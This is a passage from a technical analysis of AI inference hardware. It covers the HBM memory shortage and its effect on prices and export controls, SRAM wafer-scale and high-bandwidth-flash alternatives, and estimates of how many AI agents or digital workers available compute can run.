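The same calculation gives 2.5 for 2025 and 2.9 for TrendForce's 2027 forecast. Unless memory makers add wafers, each additional gigabyte of HBM therefore means nearly three fewer gigabytes of memory for phones, PCs and ordinary servers.

### Contracts and new factories

SK hynix expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030. According to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026), the company has signed long-term agreements with 14 major customers, typically for five years, that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Han's *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (2026) reports that such contracts cover as much as 70% of capacity across the industry. A supplier negotiating prices has an interest in predicting a long shortage, but customers would be unlikely to sign five-year contracts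 if they expected memory to be plentiful within two years.

Dylan Patel says memory makers are short of factories because they lost money in 2023 and built no new ones for three or four years. Memory prices didn't reflect the demand from long contexts until 2025, and the makers took another three to six months to start building. A plant takes about two years to build, so he expects no meaningful new factory space before late 2027 or 2028. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's production lines and lithography machines, according to Epoch AI.

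SK hynix will add some capacity sooner. Its M15X plant should reach full output by the end of 2026, mostly to make HBM4, and the first phase of its Yongin site starts full-scale operation in 2027. The company plans to double its memory capacity over five years, which is growth of only about 15% a year.

HBM output can grow faster than that because makers are moving wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM. TrendForce expects HBM's share of wafers to rise from 22% to 30% during 2027. Its *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) forecasts that HBM shipments, measured in bits, will grow 50 to 60% in 2027 and still fall short of demand.

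### Prices and memory's share of spending

According to Tom's Hardware, contract prices for conventional DRAM rose by 90 to 95% in the first quarter of 2026, 58 to 63% in the second and 13 to 18% in the third. These increases more than tripled the price in nine months.

HBM prices rose later because the makers set them once a year. TrendForce estimates that a wafer of server DDR5 began to earn more than a wafer of HBM in the first quarter. That gave the makers a reason to move wafers back to DDR5 unless HBM buyers paid more in 2027. *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다* (Park Ji-eun, 2026), on the Korean news site iNews24, reports that TrendForce now forecasts a 121% rise in the average HBM price that year. Part of the increase comes from a shift to newer, more expensive generations. If shipments also grow by 50 to 60%, buyers will spend about 3.4 times as much on HBM as in 2026.

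Memory was already the largest part of an AI chip's cost. Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52% of component costs at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Estimates of memory's share of the big cloud companies' total investment vary. Dylan Patel put it at about a third for 2026. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) puts it at 47% for 2026 and 68% for 2027, counting every kind of DRAM and flash. TrendForce made its estimate five months after Patel's, and prices rose a great deal in between.

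The 68% is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's own forecast that total investment will grow by 50% in 2027. If the companies invest $100 in 2026, they spend $47 on memory and $53 on everything else. In 2027 they would invest $150, with $102 going to memory and only $48 to processors, networks, buildings and power. It would be strange for other spending to shrink during such an expansion. TrendForce suggests that the companies could either raise their budgets further or buy less memory for each system.

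### Less memory on each GPU

NVIDIA is considering the second option for Rubin Ultra, which it plans to launch in the second half of 2027. It originally announced up to 1 TB of HBM per GPU, and in June TrendForce was expecting 384 GB. By August, NVIDIA was evaluating versions with less memory because HBM was scarce and the newest type, HBM4E, might not be ready in time. *Nvidia Weighs Radical Idea* (Liu and Liu) reported tests of at least three versions. *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정* (Kwon Seo-a, 2026) reported that some samples had 192 GB and others 256 GB, both less than the current Rubin's 288 GB.

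TrendForce wrote in August that NVIDIA had not settled the specification, although the release's headline already described a reduction. In September, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported that the company was leaning toward stacks of eight DRAM dies instead of twelve.

Shorter stacks reduce capacity but not necessarily bandwidth, because a stack has the same number of connections to the processor whatever its height. The table shows the estimated effect on agents running Kimi K2.6 with 128,000-token contexts. The calculation, made for this report, assumes 72 linked GPUs with Rubin's listed bandwidth, a speed of 35 tokens a second, and the same efficiency and delay as the earlier rack estimates.

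| HBM per GPU | Capacity limit, agents | Bandwidth limit, one token per pass | Bandwidth limit, three tokens per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 GB | 3,000 | 2,100 | 7,400 |
| 288 GB | 4,500 | 2,100 | 7,400 |
| 384 GB | 6,100 | 2,100 | 7,400 |

Without speculative decoding, a GPU with 192 GB of HBM runs as many agents as one with 288 GB, but it runs a third fewer when speculative decoding is used. The same supply of DRAM dies would equip 50% more of the 192 GB GPUs, so the world total of agents would rise by half without speculative decoding and stay about the same with it. Dylan Patel similarly says that the measure to maximise is bandwidth per wafer, and that bits per wafer matter less.

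However, Park reports that HBM in eight-die stacks will cost 10 to 20% more per gigabyte because every stack needs a base die. The extra GPUs also add costs for processors, packaging and electricity.

TrendForce says NVIDIA halved the ordinary DRAM on its next Vera Rubin modules because that type of memory will probably stay scarce through 2027. Operators will therefore have less room for the caches of waiting agents.

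### Whether bandwidth is falling behind

Micron said in its Hot Chips presentation that computing performance grows about threefold every two years and HBM bandwidth less than twofold. In Epoch AI's figures, bandwidth grows faster than compute, with total bandwidth rising 4.1-fold a year and total compute 3.4-fold. Reiner Pope said in his blackboard lecture that the ratio between the two is roughly stable from one GPU generation to the next.

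Micron's rates describe technological progress in individual devices, while Epoch AI's describe whole fleets. Epoch's bandwidth figure covers chips shipped by NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei since 2022. Its rates are higher because companies buy more chips every year, but each added chip brings both compute and bandwidth, so the number of chips doesn't affect the ratio between them. Fleet growth therefore can't explain why the two sources disagree about that ratio. By Micron's rates, the amount of arithmetic per byte of bandwidth rises by more than a fifth each year, while by Epoch's rates it falls by about a sixth.

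NVIDIA's GPU specifications show how all three statements can be defended. The last three rows are the author's calculations from figures given earlier.

| Comparison | Period | Compute | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron, device technology | two years | about 3× | under 2× |
| Epoch AI, all chips shipped | one year | 3.4× | 4.1× |
| H100 to B200, both at 8 bits | one generation | 2.3× | 2.4× |
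| H100 at 8 bits to B200 at 4 bits | one generation | 5× | 2.4× |
| B200 to Rubin, both at 8 bits | one generation | 3.9× | 2.4× |

Pope's rule that compute and memory bandwidth grow together holds from the H100 to the B200 if both chips use the same number format. If the B200 uses 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 lacks, compute grows twice as fast as bandwidth. With Rubin, compute grows faster than bandwidth even at 8 bits, so the rule no longer holds for the newest generation.

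Epoch's fleet figures also depend on which chips customers bought. During 2024, most of NVIDIA's Hopper shipments switched from the H100 to the H200, which has the same processor but more and faster memory. Sales of such chips raise total bandwidth without raising compute per chip. The gap between 3.4 and 4.1 is small enough that differences in how Epoch counts the two totals could explain some of it.

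The number of Kimi K2.6 agents with long contexts that a fleet can run at once grows with its total memory bandwidth, while the number of V4.1 Flash agents grows with its total compute.

Newer estimates of compute growth are lower. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that total compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity for agents, measured by an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold. The amount of compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

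HBM production limits how long bandwidth can keep growing at its past rate. A Rubin GPU has 2.4 times the bandwidth of a GB300 with the same 288 GB of HBM. If all production moved from the GB300 to Rubin in a single year while HBM shipments grew by 55%, the bandwidth shipped would rise 3.7-fold. Chip designers can make that switch only once per generation. In other years, bandwidth growth would have to come mostly from additional HBM. The room for caches grows only as fast as the HBM supply, even in a year with a new generation.

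### How many agents a year of HBM can run

Epoch's bandwidth total gives an estimate of how much HBM a year's AI chips contain. Epoch AI puts the bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 at 70 million TB/s. If that total was growing 4.1-fold a year, about three-quarters of it came from the latest year, roughly 2025. The Blackwell racks from that period have an average of 29 GB of HBM for each TB/s, which leads to this derivation by the author:

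bandwidth added in a year = 70 million × (1 − 1 ÷ 4.1) ≈ 53 million TB/s

HBM added in a year = 53 million × 29 GB ≈ 1.5 million TB

equivalent racks = 53 million ÷ 576 ≈ 92,000

weights of Kimi K2.6 = 92,000 × 0.5 TB = 46,000 TB

room for caches ≈ 1.5 million TB

The weights take up only 3% of the memory, even with a separate copy in every rack. The number of agents that would fit is the remaining memory divided by the cache per agent. The last column shows how many agents the same chips could run at 35 tokens a second, with one token per pass.

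| Context per agent | Cache per agent | Agents that fit | Agents that can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tokens | 0.9 GB | 1.7 billion | 380 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 4.5 GB | 330 million | 74 million |

The estimate assumes that all of a year's chips run this one model for agents and perform like Blackwell racks running at 30% of their stated bandwidth. Many chips instead train models, serve chatbots or run older software. Processing new text (prefill) would also lower the last column somewhat. However, memory makers produced more HBM than was in the chips shipped that year, because some was still in unfinished products.

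The estimated HBM total would fall to 1.2 million TB if it were based only on GB200 racks, and rise to 1.9 million TB if it were based only on GB300 racks. This uncertainty affects how many agents fit in memory but not how many can run at once, because that depends on bandwidth.

With V4.1 Flash, arithmetic capacity would allow about 2.6 billion agents with 128,000 tokens each. The world can therefore run many agents despite the HBM shortage, but the shortage makes each one more expensive and slows the growth of the total.

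### Bottlenecks other than memory

According to Epoch AI, TSMC's packaging was the scarcest component from late 2024 to early 2025, and memory took its place as packaging capacity grew. Processor wafers limited production less, because AI chips used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge supply and their designers could outbid phone makers for more. Designers will be less able to do this as Rubin and other new chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

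Dylan Patel agrees that memory is in very short supply. He thinks factory space is the main constraint in 2026 and 2027, but expects that by 2028 or 2029 it will be the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. It produces about 70 a year, and he estimates that it will produce little more than 100 a year by 2030.

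By one estimate, one gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 55,000 wafers for the processors at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 for DRAM. Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes, and the other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes about 590,000 passes a year, so a gigawatt of chips occupies about three and a half machines for a year.

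Patel expects about 700 machines to be in use by 2030. If they made only AI chips, they could make enough for up to 200 gigawatts a year, about ten times the 20 gigawatts or so that he expected America to add in 2026. But phones, PCs and other products need the machines too.

A lithography limit would largely merge with the memory limit, because DRAM makers use the same machines as processor makers, and DRAM accounts for nearly three-quarters of the wafers in Patel's gigawatt. Models with smaller caches would still help, because factories could then devote more EUV time to processors. Patel also thinks memory makers will probably introduce 3D DRAM around the end of the decade. It builds memory cells in vertical layers and would yield far more bits from each EUV pass.

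He considers electricity an easier problem. Companies can build a data center in less than a year, while a chip factory takes two to three years, and they can install their own gas turbines when connecting to the grid would take too long. He does not expect energy to be a key bottleneck a couple of years from now.

### The risk of a glut

Memory makers have long tended to build too much capacity in good years. They were losing money as recently as 2023, and SK hynix's operating margin of 80% in the third quarter of 2026 is a strong incentive to expand. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, includes overcapacity among the risks of the present shortage.

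Price rises are already slowing. CFi.CN's *HBM爆发驱动存储涨价 DRAM紧缺延续至2027年* (2026), a Chinese market report from December 2, cites TrendForce forecasts that contract prices for conventional DRAM will rise by 10 to 15% in the fourth quarter and only 3 to 8% in the first quarter of 2027. Flash prices may fall slightly that quarter. The report says SK hynix and Micron share prices already reflect an expected peak in the cycle, but it still predicts tight DRAM supply through 2027.

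The long-term contracts only partly protect the makers. SK hynix's contracts let prices follow the market within a range agreed with each customer, and the company says it will adjust the size and timing of its investments. The largest risk to its forecast may be a change in model design. If the leading companies all adopted caches as small as V4.1 Flash's, they could run the same agents with far less HBM. So far, developers have used such savings for larger models and longer contexts, which has kept demand high.

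A glut would hurt memory makers but help anyone who wants to run many agents. Memory would become cheap just as the new factories reached full output. Processors and power, rather than memory, would then limit how many agents could run.

### Export controls and China

The United States restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024. Chinese buyers had stocked up beforehand. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung alone shipped them 7 million stacks that month, worth about $1.4 billion. The known products of the four big American chip designers leave about 38% of world HBM supply in the last quarter of 2024 unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes this gap as consistent with Chinese stockpiling. The controls then effectively closed the Chinese market to the three HBM makers, and American companies bought the supply instead.

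The controls affect Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend as well as imports, because processors made in China still need HBM. A stockpile can meet that need only temporarily. China can also get HBM in complete NVIDIA chips. A US rule from January 2026 allows H200 exports to China up to half the number sold in the United States, and Epoch AI cites a press report that this could mean as many as 1 million chips. A million H200s would contain about 141,000 TB of HBM, roughly a tenth of the amount in all AI chips shipped in 2025 by the estimate above.

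According to Epoch AI, about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to China, including chips made there, and 72% to the United States. The author calculates that China could run about 10 million Kimi K2.6 agents with 128,000-token contexts if it also had a tenth of the fleet's 70 million TB/s of bandwidth. The real number would be lower, because many of these chips are older and lack the fast links of a Blackwell rack. The concentration of compute in individual data centers also matters. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

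Ten million agents is still a large workforce, so the HBM controls reduce China's capacity but come nowhere near eliminating it. Among developers who publish their designs, Chinese developers have also done the most to reduce the memory each agent needs. For a model like V4.1 Flash, a shortage of processors would limit the number of agents before a shortage of HBM did, so controls on advanced processors and EUV machines would matter more than controls on memory.

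## Alternatives to HBM: on-chip memory and flash

The HBM shortage gives chip designers a reason to try other kinds of memory, such as SRAM and high-bandwidth flash. SRAM is faster than HBM but holds less. High-bandwidth flash would hold several times more than HBM, but it responds slowly and wears out. Huxiu's *Cerebras上市市值600亿美元，晶圆级芯片对赌蒸馏速度* (2026) gives the SRAM figures in the table below. The stacked-DRAM chip is a hypothetical design from Davies and colleagues. Wang, Xue and colleagues simulated the flash in *FlashAccel* (2026).

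| Memory | Example | Capacity | Read speed | Time to read it all once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | Cerebras WSE-3, one wafer | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 2 microseconds |
| DRAM stacked on the processor | hypothetical chip | 36 GB | 30 TB/s | 1.2 milliseconds |
| HBM | Rubin, one GPU | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 15 milliseconds |
| High-bandwidth flash | six simulated stacks | 1,152 GB | 4.6 TB/s | 250 milliseconds |

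### Chips that hold the model in SRAM

The American company Cerebras makes a single chip from a whole silicon wafer, which most chipmakers would cut into dozens of chips. The chip has 56 times the area of NVIDIA's largest GPU, and SRAM takes up half of that area. Data moves very quickly within the wafer but slowly in and out of it. Huxiu puts the external bandwidth at 150 GB/s, less than a sixth of that of a single NVIDIA GPU.

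Cerebras introduced a faster system, the CS-4, in August. According to Gear Live, it uses the existing 5 nm chip, with 44 GB of on-chip memory, but doubles the clock from 1.4 to 2.8 GHz. Each agent runs faster, but the chip can't hold more agents at once because its memory is the same size.

Cerebras says its chip has 350 times the SRAM capacity and 5,400 times the memory bandwidth of a GB300 GPU (Talpade, 2026, *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*). The capacity ratio leaves out the GB300's 288 GB of HBM, which is more than six times the SRAM on the Cerebras chip.

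Groq, another American company, spread models over many chips of ordinary size. The current version, the Groq 3 LPU, has 0.5 GB of SRAM, so Kimi K2.6's 500 GB of weights would fill a thousand of them. NVIDIA licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder in December 2025, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion. In March 2026, NVIDIA announced the Groq 3 for release later that year, to work alongside its Rubin GPUs.

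### Why SRAM has almost stopped shrinking

An SRAM cell uses six transistors to store one bit. Four of them form a loop that stays in one of two states, and the other two connect the loop to the wires that read and write it. A DRAM cell needs only one transistor and a capacitor. At six transistors per bit, 44 GB of SRAM takes about 2.1 trillion transistors, more than half of the 4 trillion on the Cerebras wafer.

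The cell works reliably only if its transistors match closely. Random differences between transistors matter more as the transistors get smaller, and reading a badly matched cell can flip the bit it stores. The wafer has about 350 billion cells, so even very rare failures add up. Designers therefore cannot shrink these transistors as far as the ones that do arithmetic.

TSMC's densest SRAM cell has a published area of 0.021 square micrometres at 5 nm, 0.0199 or 0.021 at 3 nm, depending on the version of the process, and about 0.0175 at 2 nm. Two process generations therefore add only 20% to the memory that fits in a given area. A Cerebras wafer made at 2 nm, with the same share of its area given to memory, would hold about 53 GB.

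Wafers cost more with each new process, so a gigabyte of SRAM tends to become more expensive over time. It is already expensive because it takes up so much silicon. By one calculation, which assumes a large GPU die is about 800 square millimetres, a gigabyte on the Cerebras wafer takes about 510 square millimetres. A gigabyte of HBM3e takes about 45, even though HBM uses silicon less efficiently than other DRAM.

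Stacking SRAM helps with space more than with cost. Makers of server processors already bond extra layers of SRAM onto their chips, and *Cache-Resident LLM Inference in GB-Scale Last-Level Caches* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that these caches have reached gigabytes. The added layers can use an older, cheaper manufacturing process, since the newer one would barely make them smaller, but each gigabyte still needs about as much silicon as before. Stacking DRAM on the processor would change the balance between capacity and bandwidth more. The hypothetical chip with stacked DRAM in the table has over 70 times the capacity of a Groq 3 and a fifth of its bandwidth.

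### A trillion-parameter model on wafers

The author's calculation below uses Kimi K2.6, with 4-bit weights and 4.5 GB of cache for each agent with a 128,000-token context:

wafers for the weights = 500 GB ÷ 44 GB ≈ 11.4, so 12

space left = 12 × 44 GB − 500 GB = 28 GB

agents that fit = 28 GB ÷ 4.5 GB ≈ 6

agents added by each further wafer = 44 GB ÷ 4.5 GB ≈ 10

Six agents are too few to keep 12 wafers busy. Cerebras runs a model as a pipeline, in which each wafer holds a few layers and passes its results to the next. Different wafers work on different agents at the same time, so a pipeline of 12 wafers needs at least 12 agents. Zhang and colleagues show that spreading the layers over more wafers does not reduce the total cache each wafer must store, because each wafer handles fewer layers but the longer pipeline needs proportionally more agents to fill it.

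Cerebras therefore uses more wafers than the minimum. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* reports that it runs K2.6 on about 20 systems, each with one wafer. Twenty wafers would have room for about 84 of these agents.

*How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) describes a 59-wafer layout for the larger Kimi K3. Each of the model's 93 layers needs about 16 GB. The 69 linear-attention layers keep only a small fixed state for each request, so Cerebras puts two on a wafer. The other 24 layers each get their own wafer, leaving 28 GB per wafer for caches. If K3's latent vectors are as long as K2.6's, about 380 agents with 128,000-token contexts would fit, by the author's estimate. One GB200 rack could run about 1,450 K3 agents at 35 tokens a second.

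The wafers make up for this in speed. Chieng gives 1,000 to more than 2,000 tokens a second for models of this size. The table compares K2.6 on wafers and on a rack. Its totals for the wafers are upper bounds because they assume that every agent gets 1,000 tokens a second.

| Hardware | Agents writing at once | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 wafers | 6 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
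| 20 wafers | 84 | 1,000 | 84,000 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 800 | 35 | 28,000 |

Matching the rack's 800 agents would take 93 wafers. The last two rows use similar amounts of silicon, since the rack, counting its DRAM, has about four-fifths as much as 20 wafers. The SRAM on those wafers supports a tenth as many agents as the rack, but each agent runs nearly 30 times as fast.

At Pope's rent of $144 an hour for a rack, each of its 800 agents costs 18 cents an hour. A wafer would have to rent for about 76 cents an hour to match that cost per agent, although it contains as much processor silicon as 28 Blackwell GPUs. It could rent for about $22 an hour and match the rack's cost per token. Speculative decoding could more than triple the rack's output, which would lower the $22 to about $6.

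Cerebras argues that the number of simultaneous requests is the wrong basis for comparing systems, and prefers tokens per second per megawatt, measured at the same speed for each user (Owen, 2026, *How Cerebras runs a 3T-parameter model on 44 GB chips*). That is reasonable for a customer who needs fast answers. The number of agents can mislead even as a measure of total work, because 84 agents at 1,000 tokens a second generate as many tokens as 2,400 agents at 35.

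With smaller caches, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 117 MB per agent, each additional wafer would hold about 376 agents instead of ten. Twenty wafers would hold about 5,000, still well below the 28,000 calculated for the GB200 rack.

### How fast a single agent can write

Davies and colleagues asked what limits how fast one user can receive text if engineers do everything else well. Their model, LIMINAL, adds communication delays to the step time. They assume that chips exchange partial results three times in every layer, and that each exchange takes 1.5 microseconds when more than 16 chips share the work.

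For Llama 3 405B with a 128,000-token context, on 128 chips with 4 TB/s of bandwidth each, the formula gives:

memory time = 409 GB ÷ 512 TB/s ≈ 0.80 ms

exchanges = 3 × 126 layers × 1.5 microseconds ≈ 0.57 ms

speed = 1 ÷ 1.37 ms ≈ 730 tokens per second

The published result is 743 tokens a second. With the study's SRAM chips, which read 117 TB/s each, reading memory would take almost no time, but the exchanges between chips would take as long as before. The author calculates that the speed would be about 1,700 tokens a second, so 29 times the bandwidth would make the agent only 2.3 times as fast. Davies and colleagues found that doubling or quadrupling bandwidth helps a great deal. Beyond that, the delays between chips become the main limit on speed.

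A wafer shortens these delays because most exchanges stay on one piece of silicon. In the study, a hypothetical wafer-scale design cuts each exchange to 0.8 microseconds. The best designs reach 1,500 to 2,800 tokens a second with long contexts. To reach 10,000 tokens a second, Llama 3 405B would have to finish each exchange in about a quarter of a microsecond, even if memory and arithmetic took no time. The study concludes that such speeds need smaller models, shorter contexts or algorithms that generate more text in parallel.

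The paper underestimates the speed of mixture-of-experts models. It estimates 657 tokens a second for DeepSeek V3 on 128 HBM chips, assuming that every token requires reading all the weights, not just the active ones. *Serving Intelligence*, Sankaralingam's later slides on the same performance model, lists 2,400 tokens a second for DeepSeek V3 and 2,600 for Kimi K2. These figures match the formula's results when it counts roughly the active weights.

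LIMINAL is optimistic in other respects. On an H100, one matrix operation that should have taken 146 microseconds took 736, mostly because of software overheads. A detailed simulation of an unnamed commercial chip gave speeds 44% to 64% of LIMINAL's. Epoch AI's fit to real GPU benchmarks included a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step, about 18 times the total time for exchanges in LIMINAL for a model with K2.6's depth. Much of Cerebras's practical lead over GPUs may therefore come from shorter delays, and GPU makers could also shorten theirs without changing the memory.

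The study also found that at low speeds per user, DRAM designs are nearly ten times as cost-effective as SRAM and wafer-scale ones. All its authors work at NVIDIA, which sells DRAM-based systems, but the wafer calculation above supports a similar conclusion.

Faster writing shortens only part of an agent's job, because tools take time too. With the median answer length and pause from the AgentX recordings, a turn lasts 16.5 seconds at 35 tokens a second and 4.3 seconds at 1,000, so writing 29 times as fast makes the agent about four times as fast. At 10,000 tokens a second, the turn would still last 3.9 seconds. Agents that reason at length between tool calls would gain more from faster writing.

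### Keeping the caches elsewhere

Several companies now combine SRAM chips with GPUs. Shilov (2026), in *AMD and Cerebras partner on low-latency, high-throughput AI inference*, reported Cerebras's first such partnership in July. AMD's GPUs handle prefill, then send each cache to Cerebras's wafers for decode. On December 1, NVIDIA announced the same arrangement with its GB300 racks, although it has its own SRAM chip.

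Talpade reports that adding AMD's GPUs raised output per megawatt fivefold in production, with no loss of speed. Evidently, most of the wafers' capacity had been used to process prompts. The measurement covers one afternoon and one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose weights need only about two wafers, so the gain for a trillion-parameter model could be quite different. The cache still has to be on the wafers during decode, so adding GPUs does not raise the number of agents that can write at the same time.

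Agents can take turns, however. A fast agent spends about nine-tenths of its time waiting for tools, and its cache can be kept in cheaper memory during that time. Twenty wafers together have 3 TB/s of external bandwidth, enough to load a 4.5 GB cache in 1.5 milliseconds. The author calculates that the 84 places could then serve about 800 agents in rotation, close to the 1,000 or so that a GB200 rack can serve when some are waiting for tools. But those agents would bring in about 1.1 million tokens of new text a second, and prefilling it would occupy most of another GPU rack. The hybrid uses much more hardware than the GB200 rack to serve about as many agents, but it completes each agent's turns four times as fast.

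Keeping active caches outside the wafers would be too slow. The wafers would have to fetch 4.5 GB for every token, so at a combined 3 TB/s, all 20 would produce fewer than 700 tokens a second in total.

A better division computes attention on the chips that hold the caches. Attention uses only the cache and the current token's data, so separate chips can compute it and send back a small result. Zhang and colleagues built such a system from server processors, some of which held the weights in SRAM while others held the caches. It generated tokens 2 to 11.5 times as fast as standard software on the same amount of hardware, though only with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. NVIDIA plans to divide the work similarly between Groq chips and Rubin GPUs.

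On the GB200 rack, this would save the GPUs from reading 0.5 TB of weights at each step. They could then use all of the 4.1 TB they can read per step for caches, enough for about 910 agents instead of 800. Even if the weights were in infinitely fast SRAM, the HBM that holds the caches would limit the number of agents.

### High-bandwidth flash

Flash memory, unlike on-chip memory, can provide more capacity than HBM. High-bandwidth flash places stacks of flash dies beside the processor, as HBM does with DRAM. Wang and colleagues modeled 192 GB stacks, which have eight times the capacity of each HBM stack on an NVIDIA H200 and about the same read bandwidth.

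The difficulty with flash is that a read takes about 4 microseconds to return its first data, 40 times as long as an HBM read. One section of a flash die delivers only 4 KB in that time, so nearly 5,000 sections must read at once to match an H200's memory bandwidth of 4.8 TB/s. FlashAccel arranges weights in the order the model uses them and spreads caches evenly over the sections. If one section has too much to deliver, the system copies part of its data to HBM. It also fetches data into small SRAM buffers before the processor needs it.

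In the simulations, with a limit of 100 milliseconds per token, adding six flash stacks to each H200 raised output per GPU to an average of 2.49 times the original. Most of the gain came from larger batches. Eight ordinary H200s had room for 30 requests to Llama 3 405B at once, while the flash version could in theory serve 110 within 50 milliseconds per token. Without FlashAccel's changes, the flash-equipped GPU was slower than the ordinary one.

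At 100 milliseconds per token, each user gets only 10 tokens a second. A higher speed would leave much of the capacity unused. By the author's calculation, the flash on one GPU could hold about 250 caches for Kimi K2.6 agents with 128,000-token contexts, but the GPU could read only about 29 of them fast enough to give each agent 35 tokens a second. The other agents would have to wait or run much more slowly. Storing the caches of waiting agents is still useful. In recorded conversations with many turns, the larger memory reduced the tokens needing prefill by up to 89%.

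Flash's other weakness is writing. The six stacks can read 4.6 TB/s but write only 0.25 TB/s, and each cell survives a limited number of writes. Wang and colleagues calculate that caches would write up to 149,000 TB to each GPU's flash over five years, and that the flash could take 1.1 million TB before wearing out. That limit assumes a million write cycles per cell, ten times the usual number, because cached data needs to last days rather than years. At the usual 100,000 cycles, the flash would wear out in less than four years under the heaviest load they tested.

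The tested models also have large caches, between 70 and 502 KB per token. V4.1 Flash uses less than 1 KB per token, so a GPU running it would reach its compute limit long before it filled its HBM. Extra memory capacity would therefore help mainly with very long contexts.

High-bandwidth flash is at an early stage. Sandisk, which proposed it in 2025, planned to deliver the first memory samples in the second half of 2026 and expected samples of the first AI devices using it in early 2027.

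## Counting the digital workers one company could deploy

People discussing AI and the economy often count digital workers instead of agents or tokens. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an October article for Epoch AI, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million. Their calculation, which accounts for memory only indirectly, divided the tokens OpenAI's models produce in a day by the tokens a person "processes" in a working day of reading, thinking and writing.

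### How Epoch AI reached 7 million

Epoch AI estimated the supply of tokens in two ways. The first starts from hardware. OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s and used 44% of it, or 480,000 H100-equivalents, to run models. If these chips reach 5 to 30% of their stated arithmetic speed, they perform around 10²⁵ operations a day. Epoch guessed that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, had 50 to 300 billion active parameters. Each token would then take 100 to 600 billion operations, so the chips could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

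The second estimate is based on usage. ChatGPT users sent about 4 billion messages a day. At an assumed 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day, and developers using the API add perhaps a quarter as much, bringing the total to 20 trillion. This counts only the tokens customers requested, which may be fewer than the chips could produce. Epoch combined the two estimates and took 19 trillion as its median.

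It assumed that a person thinks at 380 words a minute. *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, a 2023 forecast, used the same rate and attributed it to a 2016 study. At that rate, a person thinks about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would give OpenAI 80 million digital workers.

That estimate assumes a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought. As a check, Epoch used results from METR, a research group that tests AI systems on software tasks that people have also been timed on. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour working day would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and the token supply would cover 2.4 to 24 million workers.

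Combining both approaches gave the median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The article's subtitle gives the number as "tens of millions", and according to its text, another estimate of 100,000 workers is 500 times smaller than the article's own. Both fit a figure near 50 million, so they may come from an earlier version of the calculation.

The count covers only tasks that models could already do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could fill 7 million jobs. OpenAI's computing power has also grown. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts it at 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which would raise the median to about 11 million if nothing else changed.

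### Similar totals from different assumptions

01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* estimates that the world's computing power could support 6.8 million digital workers in early 2026. The site belongs to Bojie Li, whose *Research* page says he works on AI agents and language-model systems. Li starts with 3.6 million H200-equivalent GPUs running models. Each group of eight produces 3,000 tokens a second at its peak and half that on average. A digital worker writes 100 tokens a second without pause, so eight GPUs support 15 workers. Li also divides the AI industry's revenue of $90 billion a year by the price of a worker's tokens, which gives 5 to 11 million workers. Dividing the available electricity by the power each worker needs gives 15 million.

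caseymilkweed, in *Compute as People*, starts from costs. On METR's tasks, $80 of API spending replaced about 13 hours of human labour, or roughly $6 an hour. That was half the price of an hour on an H100 at Amazon's cloud service, so each H100 counts as two workers, and the world's 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 as 8 million. The result depends heavily on the rental price. At the $2 an hour that Pope uses, $6 would rent three H100s, and the total would shrink to 1.3 million.

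| Assumption | Values used | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per working day | 240,000 to 8 million | 33-fold |
| Model size | 50 to 300 billion active parameters | sixfold |
| Utilization | 5 to 30% of arithmetic speed | sixfold |
| Revenue or hardware as the base | $90 billion a year, or 3.6 million GPUs | 5–11 million, or 6.8 million |
| Hours covered by one stream | one eight-hour worker, or three in shifts | threefold |

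Epoch's figure for one company matches Li's for the world by coincidence. Li counts 7.5 times as many chips but assumes that each produces less than half as many tokens. Li also gives each worker a stream that runs all day, whereas Epoch divides a full day's tokens by the number a worker uses in an eight-hour day, so three workers in effect share each stream. By Epoch's method, Li's hardware would support about 20 million workers, and the 8 million in *Compute as People* would become 24 million.

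### What agents use in a working day

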